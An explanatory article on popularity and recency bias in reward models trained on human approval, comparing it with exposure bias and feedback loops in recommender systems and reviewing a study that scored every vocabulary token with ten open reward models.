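# Popularity and recency bias in reward models trained on human approval

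## How reward models learn from approval, and what would count as bias

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of human judgement to predict how much people would approve of the response, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

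Developers train reward models on human approval because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Their choices reflect more than quality. A reward model has a popularity bias if it scores something higher because it is common, widely seen or widely liked, beyond what its quality or its fit to the user warrants. It has a recency bias if it scores something higher because it is newer or looks newer. Deciding whether a model has either bias requires some knowledge of how approval is turned into a score and how that score changes a language model.

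### From approval to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which are records of human approval. Lambert describes several forms of these data in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. In the most common form, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. In their early work, researchers at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie, and reduced each mark to a choice between the two responses before training. Raters can also score one response from 1 to 5, and developers can turn these ratings into choices by pairing the best-rated response with a lower-rated one. Chat products collect thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users, and image generators record which of several pictures a user picked.

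Professional workers produce most of the data behind the best-known models, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. As of 2026, he writes, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders looking for bias therefore rely mostly on published reward models and a handful of public datasets. Lambert also cautions that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

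To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of zero between the scores of two responses gives a 50% chance that a rater picks the first. A gap of 0.405 gives 60%, because exp(0.405) is about 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a 60% chance. A gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training adjusts the network until its gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if raters pick A over B six times in ten, a well-fitted network scores A about 0.405 higher than B. Adding ten points to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a raw score of 3.1 means nothing until it is compared with the score of another response to the same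 prompt.

A single score also loses a lot of information about people's preferences. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides published alongside Lambert's book, notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and in complex cases can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce a circular preference. The score also doesn't separately record why people chose as they did. Suppose raters find two jokes equally funny, but 60% of them pick the one that sounds like jokes they already know. The familiar joke ends up with a score 0.405 higher, the same gap it would have if 60% had picked it for being funnier.

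### From a score to a policy

The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, then learns to earn a high reward. Developers do not maximise the reward alone, because the policy could then put all its weight on whatever odd text happened to exploit an error in the reward model. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

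Here x is the prompt and y the response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts weight to responses that were improbable under the starting model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that shift.

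This problem has an exact solution, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use in their analysis of why trained models repeat themselves:

policy(y given x) ∝ starting model(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so r(x, y) − β log(policy / starting model) must be the same for every response. Rearranging that condition gives the formula. A real training run only approximates this optimum, but the formula indicates which way training pushes the policy.

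Training a policy on the reward model can greatly amplify small preferences. If the starting model gives the two jokes equal probability, then with β at 1, the reward gap of 0.405 makes the familiar joke 1.5 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger and the familiar joke becomes more than 57 times as likely. The policy then produces it about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

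The starting model's probabilities are also a factor in the product. If two responses earn the same reward, the policy keeps them in their original proportions, so an answer that was common before training stays common after it. A policy that mostly gives the usual answer is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is biased, and finding such a bias requires looking at the reward model's scores.

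### What "popular" and "recent" can mean

Zhang and colleagues illustrate repetition with a chat model that returns the same pun on "mugged" each of the five times a user asks for a joke about coffee. People might call that pun popular for different reasons. It may be common in text, in which case a base model (a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on human approval) gives it a high probability. Researchers call this probability typicality and use it as a stand-in for how familiar the wording is to readers. Most raters may choose the pun over another joke shown beside it, making it the majority preference. An application may have shown it to more people than any other joke, giving it the greatest exposure. Or it may have received the most clicks, upvotes or thumbs-up ratings.

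These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose an application shows the pun to 10,000 people, of whom 500 press thumbs up, and a second joke to 100 people, of whom 40 do. The pun has more than twelve times as many thumbs up, but the second joke's approval rate is eight times as high. A reward model trained on raw counts would wrongly favor the pun, which is why builders of recommender systems correct for exposure. Typicality and majority preference can differ too, since raters who see a stale joke beside a fresh one may well prefer the fresh one.

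"Recent" can refer to the content or to the votes. A response has newer content if it mentions later events, draws on a later document or carries a later date. Newer votes can differ from older ones because the public's taste or the set of models people compare has changed, whatever the responses are about. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and noted that they could repeat the collection at any time to keep up with current models and changes in preference. A reward model fitted to old votes may give low scores to a style that people have since come to like, even if the text contains no dates.

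Research on judging uses "recency" for a different effect, the tendency to favour whichever option one reads last. Swapping the two options reveals this order effect, but would not change a preference for newer material. Researchers routinely randomise positions to cancel out the order effect.

### Familiarity and ease in human judgement

The classic explanation for why raters would lean towards the familiar comes from the psychologist Robert Zajonc. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), he proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve people's attitude towards it, with no reward or information attached. He began by asking 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word they judged more favourable was also the more frequent in print.

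Then he ran experiments. In one, 72 people practised pronouncing invented "Turkish" words, some of which came up once and others as many as 25 times, and afterwards guessed on a seven-point scale whether each word meant something good or bad. Zajonc varied which words came up often, so each word was frequent for some people and rare or absent for others. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had met them more often. When he replaced the words with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at for about two seconds, the effect held for every character but one. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few encounters mattered most. Zajonc was therefore not surprised that other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, which their subjects had already met thousands of times.

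Later work suggests that the effect is more conditional. *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news outlets and voting, summarizes earlier research showing that liking often peaks at around ten presentations and, for some kinds of material, can reverse at 30 or more. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) separated absolute from relative exposure. People who had seen an item nine times liked it more when the other items in the series had appeared less often, and less when the others had appeared more often. Absolute exposure had no significant effect in that experiment. Mrkva and Van Boven conclude that repetition works partly by making an item stand out from its competitors, so familiarity and salience are harder to separate than they first seem.

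The mere-exposure effect does not always appear. In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 92 to 96 people each, showing faces up to seven times, and found substantial evidence that repetition did not change liking. Participants did prefer younger faces, as in earlier research, which suggests that the procedure could detect a preference. Faces may be a special case, since people can be reluctant to rate a stranger as unlikeable. Chow and colleagues also raise the possibility that the original effect has shrunk as researchers test it more widely.

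The leading explanation for such effects is processing fluency, the felt ease of perceiving, recalling or understanding something. According to the theory, as summarised in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024), ease produces a mildly pleasant feeling that people take as a sign that the thing is good. Besides the effects of repetition, the theory covers people's tendency to prefer typical examples of a category and names that are easy to pronounce. But ease depends on the task. People liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect a face, but disliked them when they had to sort them into male and female. Yoo and colleagues add that people sometimes value difficulty, for instance when they want to be puzzled by a work of art.

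Fluency affects judgements of truth as well as liking. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings of repeated and new statements follow bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. In *Robustness of Fluency Effects in Marketing Research*, Kehl and Landwehr (2023) estimated the average effect of fluency in marketing at about 0.61 standard deviations, though they call their analysis preliminary. Ye and colleagues also report that the repetition effect is unreliable for wildly implausible statements,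 and that explicitly labelling statements "false" removed it in one line of research.

None of these figures transfers directly to people who rate chatbots. In most of the experiments, people judge an item they have already encountered, whereas a rater usually sees a response for the first time and finds only its phrasing or type familiar. The preference for typical examples is closer to the rater's situation. Zhang and colleagues cite both mere exposure and fluency as reasons to expect raters to favour typical text. That is a fair hypothesis, but measuring the size of the effect for written answers requires preference data.

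### Holding quality fixed

Zajonc also described the main obstacle to measuring these effects, which is that people may like things because they see them often, or things may be common because people like them. For seven vegetables, he found a rank correlation of 0.96 between American farm production and students' liking, but farmers may simply grow what people like. His experiments avoided this problem by varying how often people were exposed to a word while keeping the word itself the same.

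The same logic gives a test for reward models: an experimenter can vary how popular a response is, or how new it appears, while holding its quality fixed, and see whether the score changes. Dates are fairly easy to test this way, because the experimenter can put two different years on otherwise identical passages. Whether a higher score for the later date counts as bias still depends on the question. A later date is useful to someone asking about current tax law but not to someone asking at what temperature water boils, so the higher score is clearly bias only in the second case.

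Popularity is harder to change on its own, because rewriting a sentence in more common words can also improve its quality by making it clearer. The alternative is to match responses on a separate measure of quality and check whether the more popular one still scores higher. One such measure is correctness. Frick and colleagues gathered 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and automatically checked every response against a known answer, a unit test or an explicit instruction. The reward models they tested preferred the correct response to an incorrect one in 56% to 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so a score fitted to approval can often favor an incorrect response. Correctness is only part of quality, though. When two explanations are both correct, the more conventional one may also be easier to follow, so a preference for it could be either a bias or a fair reward for clarity.

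Popularity bias is hard to measure because popularity is often evidence of quality. A standard proof or a widely used piece of software is usually common because it works, and Ye and colleagues accept that even fluency can be a legitimate sign of truth when it accompanies valid cues. If a reward model had no other information about two answers, it would often do well to favor the more common one. The bias is whatever advantage popularity still gives an answer after accounting for quality, so any error in measuring quality also distorts the estimate of the bias.

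New human votes cannot show whether a reward model is biased either. Frick and colleagues also scored reward models on their agreement with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, which is a sensible test of how well a model predicts approval. But if voters share a taste for the familiar, a reward model that copies that taste will score higher. Quality therefore has to be measured by something other than the votes. Mathematics and code have answer keys and tests, but for jokes and stories researchers fall back on human ratings of quality, which may partly reflect the taste they are trying to measure.

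## Popularity and recency in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the clicks, purchases, likes and star ratings of many users. Like a reward model, such a system turns human approval into a score. Popularity bias is better understood in recommenders than in reward models, partly because a platform can log what it showed to whom and can show some items at random. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) covers 123 papers.

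Those papers define popularity bias differently. Some researchers call any emphasis on popular items a bias, while others use the word only when a system recommends popular items more than their popularity warrants. Some imbalance is expected even when the system has no fault, because certain products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and certain films appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this the natural bias in the data, and they worry that a recommender may reinforce it.

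### How exposure becomes popularity

Users can click on or rate only items they come across, and the recommender system chooses many of those items. Users also mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a rating exists depends partly on what the rating would have been.

Interactions in recommender systems concentrate on a few items. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) uses MovieLens 1M, a public collection of 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 films, in which a few films hold a large share of the ratings and most get little attention. Some of this concentration would occur without an algorithm, since people tend to follow the majority. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how this conformity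 can reinforce itself, as each round of imitation makes the majority's choice more conspicuous.

The imbalance then enters the model's scores. Matrix factorisation, a common method, represents each user and each item as a vector, or list of numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* that popular items tend to have vectors of larger magnitude, which raises their scores for every user. The system recommends its highest-scoring items, people click on some of them, and those clicks help train the next version.

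Suppose a platform has shown item A 1,000 times and received 100 likes, and has shown item B 100 times and received 20. A has five times as many likes, but B has the higher approval rate, 20% to A's 10%. If the platform ranks items by total likes and gives the next 1,100 showings to the top item, A gets another 110 likes at the same approval rate. A then leads by 210 likes to 20, although nobody's opinion of either item has changed.

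That growth depends on the platform giving the leader every showing. If it had split the 1,100 showings in proportion to past likes, A would have received about 917 and B about 183. At the same approval rates, their total likes would be roughly 192 and 57, and A's relative lead would have shrunk. Recommendation lists are short, though, which pushes real systems towards showing only the leader.

Dividing by exposure has weaknesses too. B's 20% comes from only 100 showings, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The 20% may also be inflated if the platform showed B only to people likely to enjoy it.

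An item's clicks also depend on which other items appear beside it. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, distinguish overexposure, where the system shows some items more often than others, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside strong or weak alternatives. They describe a standard correction, the multinomial logit model, which makes the chance of choosing an item proportional to the exponential of its appeal. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry rule that reward models use.

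When people choose between two items with appeals of 3 and 1, they choose the first 88.1% of the time. If the platform adds a third item with an appeal of 2, the first item's share falls to 66.5%, though people like it as much as before. A system that treated choice rates as a measure of liking would lower its estimate of the first item's appeal. The multinomial logit model avoids this error by accounting for the other available items, but it assumes that a new item reduces every other item's share by the same proportion. Under a different choice model, the weaker of the two original items loses a larger proportion of its share than the stronger one. Krause and Oosterhuis found in synthetic data that assuming the wrong choice model makes the inferred preferences more vulnerable to exposure bias.

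Pairwise comparisons, which make up most preference data for reward models, remove only part of popularity bias. Each recorded choice includes an alternative that the rater saw, so an item cannot win merely by appearing more often. But the result still depends on which alternatives the item was compared with and on whether the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly.

### Measuring concentration

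Researchers use several measures to track these effects. Catalogue coverage is the percentage of items that appear in at least one user's recommendations. The Gini coefficient of exposure measures how unequally the system divides its showings. If n is the number of items and x(i) the number of times the system showed item i, then

G = Σ (2 × rank(i) − n − 1) × x(i) / (n × Σ x(i))

where rank 1 goes to the least-shown item and rank n to the most-shown. G is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when one item in a large catalogue gets all of it.

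Coverage and the Gini coefficient can change independently. If a system shows five films 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0 times, its coverage is 80% and its Gini coefficient is 0.52. If it shows them 97, 1, 1, 1 and 0 times, coverage is still 80%, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.78, close to the maximum of 0.8 for five items.

Average popularity is the mean number of past interactions per recommended item. Researchers measure accuracy on less popular items by dividing the catalogue into popular items (the head) and the rest (the tail), then checking for each group how often the system predicts what a user goes on to choose. This can reveal a system that performs well overall by serving the majority but fails on everything else.

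Concentrating recommendations on a few items does not by itself prove bias, because those items may deserve most of the attention. For a more informative comparison, Zhang, Feng and colleagues sorted items by popularity into ten groups, each with the same total number of interactions in the training data. A system that merely reproduced its data would give each group 10% of its recommendations. Ordinary matrix factorisation instead amplified the popularity in its data, giving the most popular group the largest share, with shares falling almost in a straight line towards the least popular group. This comparison still treats the training data as the fair standard, although past exposure had already shaped them.

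### Feedback loops

Most evidence on feedback loops comes from simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users. At each step, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item. Each user has a fixed liking for each item, so the researchers knew how satisfied users were, which no platform does. Users choose based on what they know of an item's appeal and its place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as appealing as the item in first place for a user to choose it instead.

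The researchers compared four recommenders, including matrix factorisation and a popularity ranking, with a random list and an ideal list based on users' true likings. For pairs of similar users, they measured overlap as the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. When they trained each system once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, but the difference then faded. When they retrained at every step on all earlier behaviour, every system except the random one made users more alike than the ideal list did, and this difference kept growing without a matching gain in satisfaction. Less satisfied users generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorisation and a system that matched items to users by their attributes produced similar overlap, but consumption was more unequal under matrix factorisation.

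Mansoury and colleagues started from real MovieLens ratings. In each of 20 rounds, they trained three recommenders, simulated which recommended films users would accept, and added the results to the data. The simulated users were more likely to accept films higher in the list. The average popularity of the recommendations rose for all three systems, and catalogue coverage fell. Both effects were strongest for the matrix factorisation system. Women supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes drifted further from their starting point than men's did.

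Suppose recommended films have on average θ more ratings than the films in the existing data. Adding K accepted recommendations to D existing records then raises the average popularity in the data by Kθ / (D + K). With a million records, 60,000 additions and a gap of 100 ratings, the average rises by about 5.7 ratings. The next model trains on the updated data, and this feedback loop continues only while recommended films have more ratings on average than the films already in the data.

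In both simulations the researchers wrote the rules for how people respond, and Mansoury and colleagues gave users no way to find a film except through the recommender. These assumptions partly determine the direction of the effect, and its size cannot be applied to a real platform. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that field tests are very rare in this literature, but they describe one by Lee and Hosanagar at a North American retailer. The recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, so the niche products' share shrank and overall sales became less diverse.

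### Correcting for exposure

The standard correction generalises the division in the example of A and B. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see what happened to the people who received the treatment and have to estimate what would have happened to everyone else. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by estimating the probability that each rating enters the records, called its propensity, and dividing by it. With U users and I items, the estimated average error of a set of predictions is

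(1 / (U × I)) × Σ error(u, i) / P(u, i)

where the sum runs over the ratings that users actually gave and P(u, i) is the propensity of user u's rating of item i. A rating with a 10% chance of entering the records counts ten times, because on average it stands in for ten such ratings, nine of them missing. If the propensities are correct and none is zero, the estimate is right on average.

Schnabel and colleagues showed that an uncorrected average can make the worse of two sets of predictions look far better. They filled the gaps in a set of film ratings by computer, so that they knew every rating, and then hid about 95% of them, hiding low ratings more often. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some ratings that were truly one star, and the other made the same number of mistakes on four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the uncorrected average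 put them at 0.011 and 0.173 because the records contained so few one-star ratings. The weighted average recovered both true values.

The same weights can be used in training. In a Yahoo dataset, users rated songs they chose themselves, and some also rated ten songs chosen at random. When Schnabel and colleagues trained on the self-chosen songs and tested on the random ones, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In their own dataset of coat ratings from 290 online workers, the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093.

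Propensities are usually unknown, however. For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them using a small sample of the random ratings. If an estimated propensity is twice the true one, the rating gets half the weight it should. When propensities are very small, a single odd opinion can swing the result, because a rating with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the records counts a thousand times. Weighting cannot reveal the appeal of an item that nobody saw. Schnabel and colleagues nevertheless found that rough propensities worked better than none in all their tests, while Zhang, Feng and colleagues say such methods hardly work well in practice.

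A platform can also change what it shows. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends exploration, deliberately showing items when the system is uncertain whether users will like them. In the earlier example, showing B a few hundred more times would settle whether its 20% is real. The drawback is that users see more items they do not want.

Whether a correction appears to work also depends on the test. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, distinguish tests on users' later ordinary behaviour on a platform from tests on items shown at random. Existing corrections often improve accuracy on random items but substantially reduce it on ordinary behaviour. An uncorrected model does better on ordinary behaviour because the platform's own exposure and popularity trends shape that behaviour. Chaney and colleagues make a related point about public datasets. MovieLens collects its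 ratings on a site that makes its own recommendations by collaborative filtering, so similar methods will probably look more accurate on its data than they are.

### How much popularity to keep

Removing all influence of popularity can make recommendations worse. Popular items are a reasonable first guess for a new user with no history. Klimashevskaia and colleagues add that a few familiar titles can help people trust the rest of a list, and that recommendations from too deep in the catalogue may seem obscure. Users also differ in how much they like popular items, and Abdollahpouri (2021) found in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* that existing corrections ignore this difference.

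Zhang, Feng and colleagues make the most developed case for keeping some of it. They argue that popularity influences the records in two ways. It makes people more likely to click on an item they see, and it makes the system more likely to show them the item. They want to block only the influence on showing, which inflates the counts of popular items that may not match a user's interests. Popularity is here a confounder, a common cause of both exposure and clicks. Their adjusted estimate is

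P(click | do(user, item)) = Σ P(click | user, item, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over levels of popularity z. The term "do" means that the estimate is for a case in which someone sets the item by intervention, so that its popularity has no part in the choice. An ordinary model in effect replaces P(z) with P(z | item). For a popular item, that average leans towards high values of z, and the item's score comes out too high.

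One method predicts clicks as a match score between user and item multiplied by a power of the item's popularity at the time. During training, the popularity factor accounts for clicks that popularity helped to cause, so the match score doesn't have to. When making recommendations, the method either drops the factor or replaces it with a forecast of the item's popularity in the next period.

They tested the method on clicks from the short-video platform Kwai, film ratings from the review site Douban, and likes from a Tencent video platform. They divided each dataset into ten time periods and tested on the last. The table gives recall at 20, the share of a user's later choices that appeared among the top 20 recommendations.

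| Method | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items of all time | 0.14% | 2.18% | 1.45% |
| Most popular items in the latest period | 0.74% | 3.98% | 3.60% |
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 0.54% | 2.74% | 5.53% |
| Popularity factor dropped | 1.43% | 4.53% | 7.15% |
| Forecast popularity added | 2.88% | 5.65% | 13.98% |

Dropping the popularity factor beat ordinary matrix factorisation on all three platforms, and adding forecast popularity back improved the results again, nearly doubling recall on Tencent. This supports the claim that popularity helps predict what people will choose, but it is weaker evidence that popularity reflects quality. The test-period clicks came from users who saw what the platforms chose to show them, and popular videos would have received more clicks even if they were no better. Showing users random videos would separate the two explanations,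 but academic researchers cannot impose this on a commercial platform, and companies do it sparingly because it annoys users.

### Recommenders built on language models

Many newer recommenders are built on a language model. In one common design, each item gets a short code of several tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, and similar items share parts of their codes. Developers train the model on users' histories to generate the next item's code. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined three leading systems of this kind, treating the most popular 20% of items as the head. Head items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. In one system, accuracy on head items was up to 45 times as high as on the tail, and enlarging its language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias.

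Head items also receive most interactions, so their large share is partly to be expected, but Yin and colleagues argue that training increases it further. Each training example raises the probability of the tokens in the correct code and lowers the probability of their competitors. Tokens that belong mostly to tail items are rarely correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. The effect compounds because the model writes a code one token at a time. If it overstates the odds of a popular item's token by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, the tail item ends up about five times less likely, relative to the popular item, than it should be given the data. Yin and colleagues' system starts the codes of tail items and similar popular items with the same tokens, so they compete at only one point, and it penalises unsuitable popular tokens during training. This substantially reduced the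 bias but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, find another source of amplification in the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier item in a user's history receives. Attention converts relevance scores into weights exponentially, and their analysis shows that small differences in how often items occur can become much larger differences in exposure. They also warn that when people follow a system's suggestions and the platform retrains on the results, less popular items can disappear first. Their results are theoretical and concern a simplified attention block, and they note that other parts of a full model may weaken or strengthen the effect.

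*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that off-the-shelf language models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, though they may also amplify existing biases. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark, compared the share of less popular items among the models' right and wrong predictions and concluded that a popularity bias remains. An off-the-shelf model has not been trained on a platform's click records, so any preference it has for well-known items has to come from its general training.

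### Old favourites and new arrivals

Cumulative popularity counts, including vote counts on forums, favour whatever has been available longest. Suppose one video received 900 views three weeks ago and 20 in each of the three weeks since, while another appeared this week and received 300. The older video leads by 960 to 300, although the newer one had fifteen times as many views this week.

Chaney and colleagues mention two usual remedies, counting only interactions within a recent window and giving older interactions less weight. If a view loses half its weight every week, and this week's views count in full, the older video scores 147.5 and the newer one 300. If a view loses half its weight every four weeks, the older video again scores higher, at about 586 to 300. The choice of half-life therefore decides which video the system recommends, and a news site and a film archive would reasonably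 choose very different half-lives.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues show how quickly popularity data can become outdated. Recommending the most popular items of the latest period instead of all time raised recall more than fivefold on Kwai, where the distribution of popularity shifted the most between periods, and less than twofold on Douban. On both platforms, this list beat ordinary matrix factorisation even though it ranks items in the same order for everyone. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends causal adjustment to popularity that varies from person to person as well as over time.

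*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube corrected its recommender system's bias towards older videos. According to a summary of the paper, users consistently preferred fresh videos, though not at the expense of relevance. A model trained on past viewing tends to favour older videos. The engineers therefore gave the model the age of each training example as an extra input during training. This is the time since the recorded viewing took place, not the age of the video. The model can then learn that a video drew many viewers three weeks ago and few since. When making recommendations, the engineers set this input to zero, so that the model predicts what people would watch now instead of averaging over the whole training period. The summary reports that this made a big difference.

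The example-age input corrects a bias towards the past. A system can also favour new items too much, for instance by adding a fixed bonus to every new upload. Some extra exposure for new items is justified, because without it the platform would never find out whether people like them. Beyond that, a bonus is a recency bias if it lifts new items above older ones that would suit the user better. Clicks alone may not reveal the mistake, since Klimashevskaia and colleagues observe that promoting the latest celebrity gossip can raise a news site's click rate at first but reduce engagement in the long run.

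Recommenders can also favour a user's recent behaviour. Han and colleagues analyse systems that add a bonus to the relevance scores of interactions near the end of a user's history. A setting α controls the strength of the bonus. In one common version, an interaction ten positions further back receives exp(−10α) times the weight of an equally relevant one, which is about 37% at α = 0.1 and less than 1% at α = 0.5. A high setting lets the system respond to a sudden interest in camping gear, but it may also give almost no weight to years of book purchases. Favouring recent behaviour does not necessarily mean favouring new items, since the recommended tent could be an old model.

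## Ten reward models scoring every word in their vocabulary

Anyone can test a published reward model for popularity bias without a platform's logs, because the model can score any text. One method is exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to find out which values reward models favour. Five of them had introduced the method in a 2025 study of ten open reward models, which also tested whether common words earn higher scores.

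### Scoring a whole vocabulary

The researchers began with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. Six of the models are based on Meta's Llama 3 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The ten ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all appeared on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

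The search scores every one-token answer, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The same method isn't practical for longer answers, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, far too many to score.

Many tokens are word fragments, punctuation or pieces of computer code, and capitalised versions of a word have separate entries in the vocabulary. One 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama gave "freedom" a score of 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the last two scores implies that people would choose "LOVE" over "love" about 72% of the time. The same developer's model built on Gemma gave "LOVE" its highest score. Rare words can also score highly, despite any advantage common words have. One of the Gemma-based model's highest scores went to "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation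 that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

### The frequency regression

To test for such an advantage, the researchers took word frequencies from a published list based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. For each model, they regressed a word's score on the logarithm of its frequency, so a positive slope means that more common words score higher. They did this for the original question and for two variants, which asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

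However, positive words are more frequent in English than negative ones, and they are usually better answers to a question about the greatest thing. The researchers therefore repeated the regression while controlling for sentiment, or how positive or negative expert-compiled lists rate a word. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive slope (p < 0.05).

| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
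|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

When the regression controls for sentiment, the effect mostly disappears for "best". It is most persistent for "worst", where it appears in one more model than before. The researchers conclude that controlling for sentiment did not eliminate the effect, which is fair for "worst" but overstated for "best".

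The control changes the two questions in opposite directions because sentiment does. When a regression leaves out a variable that matters,

slope without sentiment = slope with sentiment + (effect of sentiment on score) × (rise in sentiment per unit of log frequency)

Suppose the slope of score against log frequency is 0.10 for both questions when sentiment is included, and sentiment rises by 0.05 for each unit of log frequency. If one point of sentiment adds 1 to the score for "best" and subtracts 1 for "worst", the slopes without sentiment are 0.15 and 0.05. Leaving sentiment out overstates the frequency effect by half for "best" and understates it by half for "worst".

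The counts are a coarse measure. If frequency had no effect, chance would produce a significant positive slope in fewer than one of the ten models on average, so even two is more than expected. But the models share base models and developers, so they are not ten independent tests. Several models also seem close to the threshold of significance, because the counts after the control are 2 for "best" and 5 for "greatest", even though each model scored words very similarly for both. The control may also have made a real effect harder to detect by shrinking the sample, since sentiment lists cover only a few thousand English words.

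The counts also do not show how large the effect is. A slope of 0.1 would be small in a model whose scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 but very large in one with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the ten models include both. In most of them, the majority of tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. Training pushes a policy towards the high-scoring tokens, so a slope fitted mainly to low-scoring ones may be of little use for predicting which words the policy would end up using.

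### Whether common words are better answers

Sentiment is only a rough stand-in for quality. "Death" and "war" are common words and sensible answers to a question about the worst thing ever, while "ordeal" is rarer and clearly negative but a weaker answer. A reward model that scored words only on quality could therefore still produce a positive slope after the control for sentiment. This objection applies to the result for "worst" as much as to the others.

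The study's data would allow a stricter control for answer quality. A good answer to "best" is usually a bad answer to "worst", so adding a word's two scores cancels much of the effect of suiting one question. If common words still had higher totals, quality would be a less likely explanation. The researchers ranked tokens by this total but reported no regression of it on frequency. The evasive replies "depends", "subjective" and "Impossible", which suit either question, ranked near the top, while code fragments and the names of ethnic and religious groups ranked near the bottom.

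Human ratings would be a more direct check, because they would show whether people also prefer common words, and by how much. No human rated the words in the regression, so the slope cannot separate a bias towards familiar words from an accurate prediction of what people would choose.

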